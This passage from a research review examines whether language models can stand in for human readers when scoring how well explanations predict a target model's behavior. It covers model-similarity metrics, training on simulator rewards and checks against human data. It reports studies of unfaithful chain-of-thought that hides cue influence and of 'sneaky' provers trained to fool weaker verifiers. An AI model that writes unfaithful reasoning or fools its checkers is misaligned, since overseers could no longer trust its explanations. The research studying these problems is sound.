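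The comparison also depends on how the lead is measured. GPT-4's explanations led to 24% fewer wrong predictions than GPT-3.5's on StrategyQA and 46% fewer on the preference data, so by this measure its lead was nearly twice as large where it was also the reader. These figures don't establish whether GPT-4 has an advantage in reading its own explanations. Testing that would require people and GPT-4 to read both models' explanations of the same answers. GPT-4's agreement with people on the preference data (a kappa of 0.296) doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't show whose predictions were closer to the target when they disagreed.

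### How similar are models' mistakes?

A shared gap like the one about pigs matters only if models often have the same gaps. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the paper's measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. CAPA has the same formula and scale as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

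Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, so two models that both lean only slightly towards an answer count as less alike than two that are both certain of it. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has k options, then

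chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The last part assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models always answer with certainty and are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 ÷ 3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 12%, observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.42. Older measures of error consistency also count two different wrong answers as agreement, which makes models look more alike than they are.

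Now suppose one of these models is the target and the other is a simulator that takes the task-solving shortcut. The simulator's simulation accuracy is 72%, compared with 52% for an unrelated model that knows just as much. The similarity also raises the no-explanation baseline, which leaves less for an explanation to add. Resemblance to the target can therefore make the explanation gain look too small, although a shared gap like the one about pigs can make it look too large. The effect of resemblance on simulation accuracy is easier to predict, since similar errors generally raise it.

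Goel and colleagues found that language models tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Nine models graded other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers, and their scores correlated with how similar they were to the model being graded (0.84 on average). Part of this correlation arises because better models also resemble good judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% compared with 51%).

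Unlike these judges, a simulator can't raise the score just by approving of an explanation, because its predictions are checked against the target's actual answers. But the cause of the judges' bias can also affect simulators. A judge that shares a model's mistaken belief marks the resulting error as correct, and a simulator with the same belief predicts that error.

Choosing a reader from another company may not be enough to avoid this. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. If this trend continued after early 2025, two leading models from rival companies may now make more similar mistakes than two weak models did then.

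The study has no human answers, so it doesn't show whether models resemble each other more than they resemble people. Its multiple-choice questions also have correct answers, which many questions about a target model's behavior don't. Its results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

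### Eighteen targets and five readers

The study by Mayne and colleagues gives the best picture of how much results depend on the model that plays the reader, because five such models, called simulators, read the same explanations by 18 target models. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations from the most helpful targets reduced the simulators' errors by about a third, after counting any new errors the explanations caused. With explanations by Gemma 3 4B, the highest-scoring target, wrong predictions fell from 29.6 per hundred to 18.8.

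The experiment shows that explanations help the five language models that served as readers predict a model's behavior. It included no human readers, although Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe their metric in an online summary as measuring whether explanations "help people predict" that behavior.

Stronger simulators gained less, even after normalization, but the gains depended more on the subject than on which model played the reader. Average normalized gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

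The five simulators produced fairly similar rankings of the targets by how useful their explanations were. Mayne and colleagues measured this similarity with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.75, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between two simulators, so a study with only one of the five as reader would often have ranked some targets differently. Averaging over four simulators at a time raised W to 0.95, but any two groups of four chosen from five simulators share three members, so their rankings could hardly differ much.

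A target's unusual behavior can affect its score. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest target, gave the same answer to nearly every question within a dataset. In the standard test, its explanations had the lowest normalized gain of all, 11%. Mayne and colleagues then tried a baseline in which simulators were given only the new question, without the target's original answer. Against that baseline, Qwen3-0.6B had the highest gain of the six Qwen models. The researchers explain that it behaved least like the simulators, so the simulators predicted it poorly until they had some information about it. When a simulator has no information about the target, it seems to predict answers like its own.

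### Five readers making the same mistake

After reading the explanation, all five simulators were wrong on 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the target. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the simulators might have gotten some of these predictions wrong without them too. With explanations by Gemma 3 27B, simulators were wrong 19% of the time on average, and all five were wrong 6.2% of the time. The simulators' errors were therefore far from independent, since if they were independent, all five would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

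Shared habits are only one possible reason the models made the same wrong predictions. An explanation that doesn't match the target's behavior will mislead any careful reader. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve. People would probably have predicted, as the models did, that it would let the car continue again. In other cases the explanation may have been ambiguous, and all five models may have read it in a way that people would not. The 85% agreement that Poché and colleagues found among three simulators is also hard to interpret, since readers can agree that often because they are competent or because they share a bias.

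### Do relatives of the target predict it better?

Four of Mayne and colleagues' five simulators were also target models, so in a few cases a model predicted its own behavior. In all, 18 of the 90 target-simulator pairs were models from the same developer's family, if the open-weight gpt-oss-20b counts as a relative of GPT-5. Mayne and colleagues inspected the results for favoritism. Gemma 3 27B seemed to favor explanations by Gemma models. The two OpenAI simulators showed no preference for GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the Gemini models relatively low scores. The researchers consider any bias marginal.

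Another of their experiments allows a rough check, because it excluded simulators from the target's own family. Its main purpose was to test whether a target's own explanation is more useful than one by an outside model that had given the same answer. In the table, the first column of normalized gains averages the published scores of the three largest targets in each family (two for Gemini). The other columns show that experiment's results.

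| Target family | All five simulators | Simulators from other families only | Other families only, with an outside model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 32.9% | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.1% | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 29.7% | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 29.6% | 32.9% | 30.2% |

If simulators from the target's own family had a large advantage, removing them should have lowered the gains. The gain barely changed for Gemma and rose for the others. The gains for GPT-5 and Gemini may have risen because the excluded simulators, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, benefited least from explanations in general. The comparison is also inexact because the experiment used only questions on which an outside model had given the same answer as the target. Claude's figure changed by half a point even though no simulator belonged to its family. Still, Claude's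 explanations helped simulators from other families, so belonging to the same family can't be the main source of the gains.

Mayne and colleagues emphasize that a target's own explanations beat those of outside models by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence that models know something about themselves. But the outside explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Models from different companies may judge these cases by similar criteria, or the important features may be so obvious that any sensible explanation would mention them. A person who read only the target's answer might think of the same features without help, and would then gain less from the explanation than the models did.

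### Is the target its own best reader?

If sharing the target's knowledge and habits gave a simulator a large advantage, the target should be the best simulator of itself. *Would this change your answer?* tested a version of this idea with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. One copy of each model learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behavior, and a second copy learned to predict how they would affect the other model's. For each target, both learners trained on the same 23,944 examples. On new examples, neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

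This result is evidence against a large built-in advantage only under the conditions tested. The learners were trained, which can teach an unrelated model the target's habits, whereas most simulators receive only a prompt. The learners also saw no explanations. An earlier study of the same two models did find a self-advantage on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the answer. The newer paper suggests that its more varied task may need more training data before such an advantage appears.

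### When the reader resembles the author of the test

A reader can also resemble the model that wrote the test questions or the explanation. This problem arose in the main experiments of *Would this change your answer?*, which used CHIVE, an automated system in which Claude Opus 4.6 looks for odd behavior in a target model's responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output range of some code in 26 of 30 responses. After Claude renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

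The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior substantially. In some conditions it could also use tools that describe the target's internal activity in words, and these descriptions served as the explanation. The targets were Gemma and Qwen models, so the reader was not predicting a model from its own family. However, Claude models had found the behaviors, chosen the edits and written the questions, and the reader, as another Claude model, might have predicted which edits they would treat as promising.

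To rule this out, the researchers repeated the Gemma test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. Each score below is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen edit that works above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the reader could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle (answers questions about internal activity) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
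| With natural-language autoencoder (describes it freely) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder (lists active features) | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Claude shows no obvious benefit from having related models write the test, since GPT-5.5 did just as well. No tool helped any of the readers, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of model, but how harmful a tool appears depends on the reader. With Gemini as the only reader, the natural-language autoencoder would have looked seriously misleading, though it made almost no difference for the other two. The same paper's trained explanations are a more extreme case, because they helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones.

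The researchers did not test people. They defend the method on the grounds that the correct answers come from rerunning the target on the edited prompt, so they don't depend on any model's judgment. They also measured whether the tools help an AI agent that investigates other models, and there a language model is an intended user, not a substitute for one. A post about the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, recommends treating causal claims that rest on these tools as only "suggestive evidence", including those in the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. That caution is sensible, but whether the tools help human investigators remains untested.

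### When the same model writes and reads the explanation

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen3-32B, both to write explanations and to read them. It explained the moves of three small neural networks that play Crafter, a survival game, each trained to prefer different goals. The writer used analysis tools to explain a network's move. The reader then derived five predictions from the explanation, each naming a change to the game and the move the network should then make. The researchers made each change and ran the network to check the prediction.

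Kim and colleagues' method, in which the writer tests its claims on the network before finishing the explanation, scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. They justify using a model as the reader much as the CHIVE researchers do: the network's actual moves decide the score, so the reader can't reward an explanation for sounding good. But the reader also chooses the tests, and it may understand a vague phrase exactly as the writer meant it because both are the same model. A smaller reader, Qwen3-8B, gave lower scores but still ranked the new method first. It belongs to the same model family, so its ranking doesn't rule out this problem. Kim and colleagues list the single model family and the lack of human validation among their limitations.

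They also ran a test of shared assumptions on three classifiers that predict diabetes, repeat offending and credit risk. Qwen3-8B wrote explanations without access to the classifiers' inner workings or to analysis tools, and another copy used them to predict how changes to a case would affect the classifier's output. This method scored 0.74, where guessing gives about 0.5, and beat every other method, including those that examined the classifier. The writer and the reader could do well by assuming that the classifier had learned what most people would expect, such as that high blood sugar points to diabetes.

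Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature (blood sugar, number of earlier crimes or size of the loan) and retrained it. The language model's assumptions stayed the same but fitted the retrained classifiers less well. The uninformed explanations' score fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, while the score of the method that checks its claims stayed at about 0.7. The effect was largest for repeat offending, but for diabetes the uninformed explanations scored higher after the change. Retraining may also have altered the classifiers in other ways, so Kim and colleagues treat the result as a diagnostic, not as proof. As with film reviews, a person could also have scored well on the original classifiers by relying on the same assumptions.

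## What happens when explanations are trained to satisfy a model simulator?

Training a target model to write explanations for a model simulator raises that simulator's accuracy. The gains are large when the counterfactuals are all of one known kind but very small when they vary. In one 2026 study, the benefit carried over to a model from another company. No study appears to have tested whether people also predict better from explanations trained this way.

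### From measurement to reward

A simulator that reads explanations differently from people makes the measurement less accurate. If its score is used for training, the difference also changes the explanations themselves, because training reinforces whatever raises the simulator's accuracy, whether or not a person could use it.

Suppose an explanation's score with a model simulator is the sum of how much the explanation helps people and an effect specific to the simulator. Across explanations, these two parts vary independently and are normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The simulator-specific part averages out over many explanations, so the simulator's average score matches people's. But if a training step samples 16 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, that explanation scores 10 points above the mean on average,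 while people gain only 5. If later steps find no new ways to help people, any further gain in the score is specific to the simulator.

Chen and colleagues proposed such training based on GPT-4's agreement with people. They doubted that training on human approval would make explanations more precise, since plausibility was barely correlated with precision. But they had measured GPT-4's agreement with people on explanations that were not trained to suit GPT-4, so that agreement might not hold after training, as in the invented example.

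The score still depends on the target model's actual answers, so an explanation can't earn a high reward just by sounding convincing. However, training can raise the score by making the target's answers easier to predict, without improving the explanations. If simulators predict answers without using the explanations, as Poché and colleagues suspect, the reward will hardly depend on what the explanations contain.

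### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides the most detailed test of the idea. The explanation is the reasoning the target model writes before it answers. All questions have two options, and there are two kinds of counterfactuals.

For the first kind, Hase and Potts add a cue to a question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a fake code comment that marks one option as correct. The counterfactual is the same question without the cue, so the simulator has to work out whether the cue changed the target's answer. The six cues used in training changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 35% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Six other cues, kept for testing, changed its answers on 16%.

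For the second kind, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. Hase and Potts select questions on which the target and the simulator disagree about the correct answer, which makes the task-solving shortcut less useful. This selection also ties the training data to that simulator, since a person might disagree with the target on different questions.

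Each round of training has five steps:

1. The target answers the counterfactual once and the original question one or more times, writing out its reasoning.
2. The simulator predicts the answer to the counterfactual from the original question, the target's reasoning and its answer. It then makes a second prediction without the reasoning, which gives the no-explanation baseline.
3. Reasoning counts as faithful if the first prediction is correct. If only one of the two predictions is correct, the reasoning has either helped or misled the simulator, and the example gets a weight of 5 in training.
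4. If none of the reasoning is faithful, an untrained copy of the target rewrites it, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. For cues, the rewritten text says openly that the cue influenced the answer.
5. The target trains on the faithful and unfaithful examples.

The last step minimizes

loss = −R × ln(p) − 0.4 × R × ln(1 − q)

where R is the weight, p is the probability that the target writes the faithful reasoning and its answer, and q is the same probability for the unfaithful version. The loss falls as p rises and q falls.

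The targets were gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, and the main simulators were Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from MMLU, SNLI, two sets of moral questions and a set of law questions. Most experiments used 1,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing.

### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

For cues, Hase and Potts report the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

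The G-mean is zero for a simulator that always attributes answers to the cue, or never does. With gpt-oss-120b as the target, training raised the G-mean by 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on the other four datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. (These rates imply a rise of about 57 points, above the range given here, so they may come from a different run than the averages.) Without the reasoning, the simulator's score hardly changed after training, so the improvement came from the explanations.

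In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which their husband had been saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the target's reasoning describes the act as minor and concludes that it wasn't wrong, without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, the reasoning gives reasons why the act was wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A person could probably also predict from this later reasoning what the target would answer if the user had given no opinion.

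The gains on model-written counterfactuals were much smaller. The explanation gain rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday moral questions and law, the simulator's accuracy rose mainly because the target's answers became easier to predict without the reasoning. On MMLU, accuracy did not improve. *Would this change your answer?* takes the contrast between cues and other counterfactuals as a sign that good results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general.

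Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason for the contrast. They put the cue in the counterfactual instead of the original question, so the target's reasoning had to describe how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. The target could only guess which cue to discuss, and if it wrote about a code comment when the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion, the reasoning was no help. Model-written counterfactuals may pose the same problem, because they can change a question in many ways. Many real uses of explanations also pose it, because a person who wants to anticipate a model's behavior seldom knows in advance what will change.

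The target's gains from training on cues carried over to other datasets. After training on MMLU, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gained 28 to 47 points on science, moral and medical questions. But training on one kind of counterfactual did not help with the other. Cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, were also difficult. Even training Qwen3-235B on such cues raised its G-mean on new questions only from 53% to 57%.

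### Improvement or adaptation to one reader?

Hase and Potts did not test people, and they don't report how well a simulator left out of training could predict the model's behavior from the trained reasoning. Their tests on new cues and datasets show whether the training carries over to new questions, but not whether it carries over to new readers. They did compare simulators as the source of the reward. Training with rewriting worked well with each simulator, while plain reinforcement learning gave weak results with most of them and did best with one that reasoned before predicting. The choice of simulator can therefore affect what training achieves.

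Several results could show whether trained explanations have really improved.

| Change after training | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Only the training simulator predicts better | The explanations have adapted to that reader |
| Unseen simulators also predict better, but people don't | The explanations contain information that only models can use, or rely on assumptions that models share |
| Accuracy rises equally with and without the explanation | The target's answers have become easier to predict |
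| Unseen simulators and people predict better, and people can read the text as easily as before | The explanations have improved |

The only information Hase and Potts give about readability is the length of the reasoning and some examples. Plain reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning by 36%, from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it about the same length, at 133 words.

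Length is a poor guide to clarity, though. In one example, a parent has stopped taking a son camping because the son can swim, and the counterfactual changes the reason to his not being able to swim. The trained reasoning includes the muddled phrase "lacking that skill would not be a prerequisite for attending," where the skill is swimming. A person might have to read this twice, but the simulator then correctly predicts that the target will reject the second reason too.

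### An unseen model reader

Explanations trained with one model can help another predict behavior. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write short rules describing how it handles various kinds of request, such as those that elicit hate speech. For the reward, the same model acted as a jury whose members took different ethical positions and judged whether its responses fit the rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the training, then used the rules to predict whether Llama would refuse or comply with 400 borderline requests. Training raised Gemini's normalized gain from −0.09 to 0.81. The negative value means that the original rules made its predictions slightly worse.

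In a second test, Gemini used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards. This is good evidence that the rules were not merely fitted to Llama's interpretation of them. But Gemini wrote the requests in both tests, and no people took part.

In another version of the training, Pres and colleagues trained Llama's responses to fit its rules, instead of the reverse. The jury's score rose, but Gemini's normalized gain fell to −0.29, which shows how misleading the training score can be. Pres and colleagues point out that the rules were still vague, so different models could disagree about which requests the rules covered.

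In early attempts, the model often learned to give "be safe" as its rule for every kind of request. A jury with the same idea of safety as the target may find this rule consistent with everything the target does, but a person can't use it to predict a refusal. Pres and colleagues prevented this by prescribing what each rule had to cover, adding other rewards and giving the jurors conflicting ethical views. The problem returned with Qwen3-8B, which complied so readily that the training data contained too few refusals to favor a specific rule over a vague one.

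Testing explanations on one unseen model may not be enough. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained explanations had mixed effects on weak and strong simulators, so an experimenter with only one simulator could have concluded either that the training helped or that it didn't. This happened even though the explanations had not adapted to a particular reader, since the training imitated written reports and did not use a simulator's score.

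### What happened when people were the readers

The closest precedent with human readers is about checking solutions to school math problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions and a smaller one to judge whether they were correct. The large model earned rewards for convincing the small one, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Each round began with a new small model, trained on solutions from earlier rounds.

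Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They judged the sneaky ones less accurately, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Training on a model reader therefore made the text easier for people to check, but the solutions were somewhat less accurate than when only correct answers were rewarded.

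The choice of reader mattered here too. Small models with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the large model's computing power worked. A reader as large as the writer led to solutions that were hard to read. One with a ten-thousandth of the writer's computing power made training unstable, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. They also attacked the small models by training a writer only to convince them. In the early rounds, this writer could get high scores from a small model with a thousandth of its computing power when fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. The small model didn't resist this attack until the fourth round of retraining.

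These results may not carry over to simulation. A clear solution to one problem may reveal little about how the model will answer the next. A simulator's reward also depends on the model's real answers, which makes this kind of deception harder. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), uses a separate model to translate finished solutions into a form easier to check. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the older method, but legibility was not tested on people.

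A study of chess tutors suggests that a simulator fitted to human data may give a better training signal. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on individual players' recorded moves. These simulators matched a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to act as that player. Human experts rated a tutor trained with such a simulator as more accurate, better at guiding and more personalized than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

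However, no real students learned from these tutors. A language model wrote the chess advice in the simulators' training data, and a chess engine supplied the move the student should make in response. The simulators therefore learned from people's moves, but not from how people respond to advice. If the simulators follow advice more readily than real players do, they could reward a tutor for advice that players would not understand.

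Neither expert ratings nor a model's ratings can settle that question. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models gave high ratings to machine-written explanations of a learning strategy, but people who read them did no better than people who taught themselves. Short explanations by experts did help learners who started out stronger, although these subgroup comparisons were exploratory. The paper attributes the mismatch to rating criteria that did not penalize complexity. The explanations had not been trained to earn high ratings, and such training might have made the mismatch worse.

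In the missing experiment, people would read a target model's reasoning from before and after training on a simulator's score, and predict the model's answers to new questions. For cues, a few hundred predictions could be enough to detect a benefit as large as the simulator's. For model-written counterfactuals, the largest improvement in explanation gain was 1.5 points. If people were right about 75% of the time, detecting a difference that small would take about 13,000 independent predictions for each version of the reasoning.

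## How can a model simulator be checked against people?

To check a model simulator, researchers must give it and human readers the same explanations and answer choices, and must also have both make predictions without the explanations. A few hundred human predictions can test whether the simulator agrees with people on individual items, but measuring a small gain from explanations takes thousands. If the simulator differs from people, researchers can still use its predictions by correcting them with the human ones, though this saves little human work when the simulator and people are often right on different items.

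### Setting up the comparison

Each of these steps removes a possible source of error.

1. Decide what the model's score is for, and what result would count as a failure, before collecting any data. Choosing between two explanation methods requires a different kind of agreement from finding explanations that mislead people.
2. Draw the test items at random from the set on which the model will later work alone. Draw whole explanations with all their counterfactuals, because predictions based on the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together.
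3. Give people and the model the same material. Mills and colleagues did this, adapting only the instructions for human readers. Facts about the test also count as material. If people know that the target is wrong on half of the items, the model should know it too.
4. Give both the same answer options. Hong and Roth's gains are hard to compare because only the models could decline to guess. A simple solution is to make every reader choose an answer and then say whether the explanation supports it. The same responses then give both simulation accuracy and simulation precision.
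5. Measure the no-explanation baseline for both. Each person should see an item either with the explanation or without it, because a second look at the same item gives them practice. A model can do both in separate conversations.
6. Have at least three people read each item in each condition. With only one human reader, nobody can tell whether the model is unusual or the person is.
7. Include an explanation that clearly reveals something useful about the target and one that reveals nothing. If people gain nothing from the useful one, or the model gains from the empty one, the test has a fault.
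8. Fix the model's prompt using other items. A researcher who tries ten prompts on the test items and keeps the one that agrees best with people will partly be selecting for luck.

With 100 counterfactuals, three readers and two conditions, people make 600 predictions, which cost $360 at the $0.60 per judgment that Chen and colleagues paid. That number is reasonable for a first test of agreement on single items, but too small to detect most gains. If people are right about 65% of the time and all predictions are independent, the gain has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Reducing this to 2 points takes about 2,300 predictions and $1,400, or more if readers of the same item tend to make the same mistakes.

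### Comparing items, scores, rankings and gains

The right comparison depends on how researchers will use the model.

| Use of the model | What to compare | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding explanations that mislead people | Predictions on each item | People agree on a wrong prediction and the model makes the right one |
| Estimating how well people predict | Average accuracy with the explanation | The averages differ by more than sampling error can explain |
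| Choosing between explanation methods | Rankings of the methods | A method that clearly helps people more ranks lower for the model |
| Estimating how much explanations help people | Each reader's gain over its own baseline | Accuracy with explanations is similar but the baselines differ |

For single items, agreement with the majority of several people is a stricter standard than the kappa between two people.

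Comparing how a model and people rank explanation methods is a useful check only if there are several methods and their benefits to people clearly differ. A model that ranks three methods at random will match the human order one time in six, but with five methods it will match only one time in 120. If people's scores for the five methods are nearly equal, the human order is mostly due to chance, so matching it is little evidence that the model can replace human readers.

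Researchers should repeat the comparison when the task, the target model or the simulator changes. Even a small change of task can matter. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that, when labeling images of skin lesions, all the tested models were acceptable substitutes for people on questions about color but had difficulty with questions about shape. A new target may write explanations that are harder for people to follow, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. If only the simulator changes, researchers can reuse the human predictions by giving the new simulator the same items.

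### Choosing items that reveal shortcuts

A model and a group of people can agree closely on a test that reveals nothing about explanations, because both can answer the questions without using them. Poché and colleagues end their study of shortcuts with five recommendations for preventing this. The recommendations were written for model simulators, but most also improve tests with people.

They recommend including more of the target's errors than an ordinary sample would contain, to expose readers who solve the task themselves instead of predicting the target's answers. The extra errors change the average score, so researchers need to adjust it before applying it to ordinary use. Suppose a reader predicts 90% of the target's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the reader scores 65%. If the target is normally right 90% of the time, the reader's accuracy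 in ordinary use is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 85%.

They also recommend a leakage baseline, such as the class-naming text that outscored every real concept method. If such a baseline scores as well as real explanations, those scores are no evidence that the explanations describe the target model.

Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators, favoring better models, and reporting each simulator's results separately. Separate reporting matters because one of their four simulators showed the opposite pattern to the other three. Favoring better models makes sense for finding out what information an explanation contains. It can be a mistake for predicting human results, because a stronger model may not need help on items where people do. For that purpose, researchers should use human data to choose the model.

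Tests also need enough repetitions. With 20 predictions, one answer moves the score by 5 points, and an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points. Poché and colleagues therefore pooled their 50 sets of items in groups of five, so each score came from 100 predictions. That reduced the standard error to about 4.6 points, but concepts usually added only one to three points, so they still needed many such scores. They advise reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance, because even a tiny benefit can be significant in a large test.

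Last, they recommend using new or difficult tasks that a model can't easily solve from its training. Such tasks also make the comparison with people fairer, because the model's extra knowledge gives it less of an advantage.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappa measures agreement but includes no threshold for how much is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose a decision rule that compares the model with each person in turn. When the model is a simulator, its labels are its predictions of the target's answers.

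1. At least three people label the same items. The paper recommends 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, find the share of the other people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the person left out.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
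4. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Then test whether the model's result is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for making several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people against whom the model passes. If it is at least 0.5, the model may replace human annotators.

The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for online crowd workers.

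Suppose three students and a model predict a target's answers to 100 counterfactuals. When the first student is left out, the model matches the other two students better on 12 items, the first student matches them better on 16, and the two tie on 72. The model is at least as good on 84% of the items and the first student on 88%. With the allowance of 0.15, the model's rate has to be significantly above 0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73, and 0.84 is (p = 0.02). If the results for the other two students are the same, all three comparisons remain significant after the correction, and the model's winning rate is 1.

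With an allowance of 0.1, the same model would fail against all three students (p = 0.13). In the paper's experiments, the models failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

Unbalanced answers can also distort the test. In one dataset of summaries, people gave the highest score for consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed on consistency because its scores were skewed in the same way, although its ratings over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. In a simulation test, a model that nearly always predicts "yes" could pass if people nearly always do too. The paper suggests giving more weight to the rarer answers.

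A researcher could also make the test easier to pass by recruiting careless readers. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report who the readers were and how well they agreed with one another. They also recommend testing each subject area separately. A single average could hide that the model failed in two of five areas.

The later AltRA-Test is more practical for online studies because it works even if each person labels only a few items. In computer simulations with four possible answers, Omar and colleagues found that when a model was a better annotator than people, the test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. The test needs more items when answers are yes/no or there are few readers, and tests of whether explanations predict a model's behavior often have both.

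The test was also checked on an image dataset with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompting technique were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Neither test's standard version shows whether a model reflects the differences between readers. Omar and colleagues offer two variants for this purpose. One runs the test separately for each group of people, such as experts and beginners. The other also rejects a model that makes the panel agree too much, since such a model would hide cases where an explanation helps some readers and confuses others.

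### Correcting many model readings with a few human ones

Even a model that fails these tests can help to estimate an average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method that combines many machine predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Here, the trusted measurement is whether a person predicted the target correctly on an item, and the machine prediction of that result is whether the model simulator predicted the target correctly on the same item.

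Suppose a model simulator reads 2,000 items and is right on 80% of them. The model and one person per item also read 200 further items, on which the model is right 78% of the time and people 64%. On these shared items, the model's accuracy is 14 points too high as an estimate of people's, so the method subtracts 14 points from its accuracy on the larger set:

corrected estimate = 0.80 − (0.78 − 0.64) = 0.66

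This removes the model's average bias, but the result can still be less precise than an estimate from the 200 human readings alone. Its standard error is

√(variance of the difference ÷ shared items + variance of the model's result ÷ model-only items)

On each shared item, the difference is 1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the person is right, and 0 otherwise. If the two differ in this way on 30% of the items, the variance of the difference is 0.30 − 0.14² = 0.2804. The model's own variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the standard error is

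√(0.2804 ÷ 200 + 0.16 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0385

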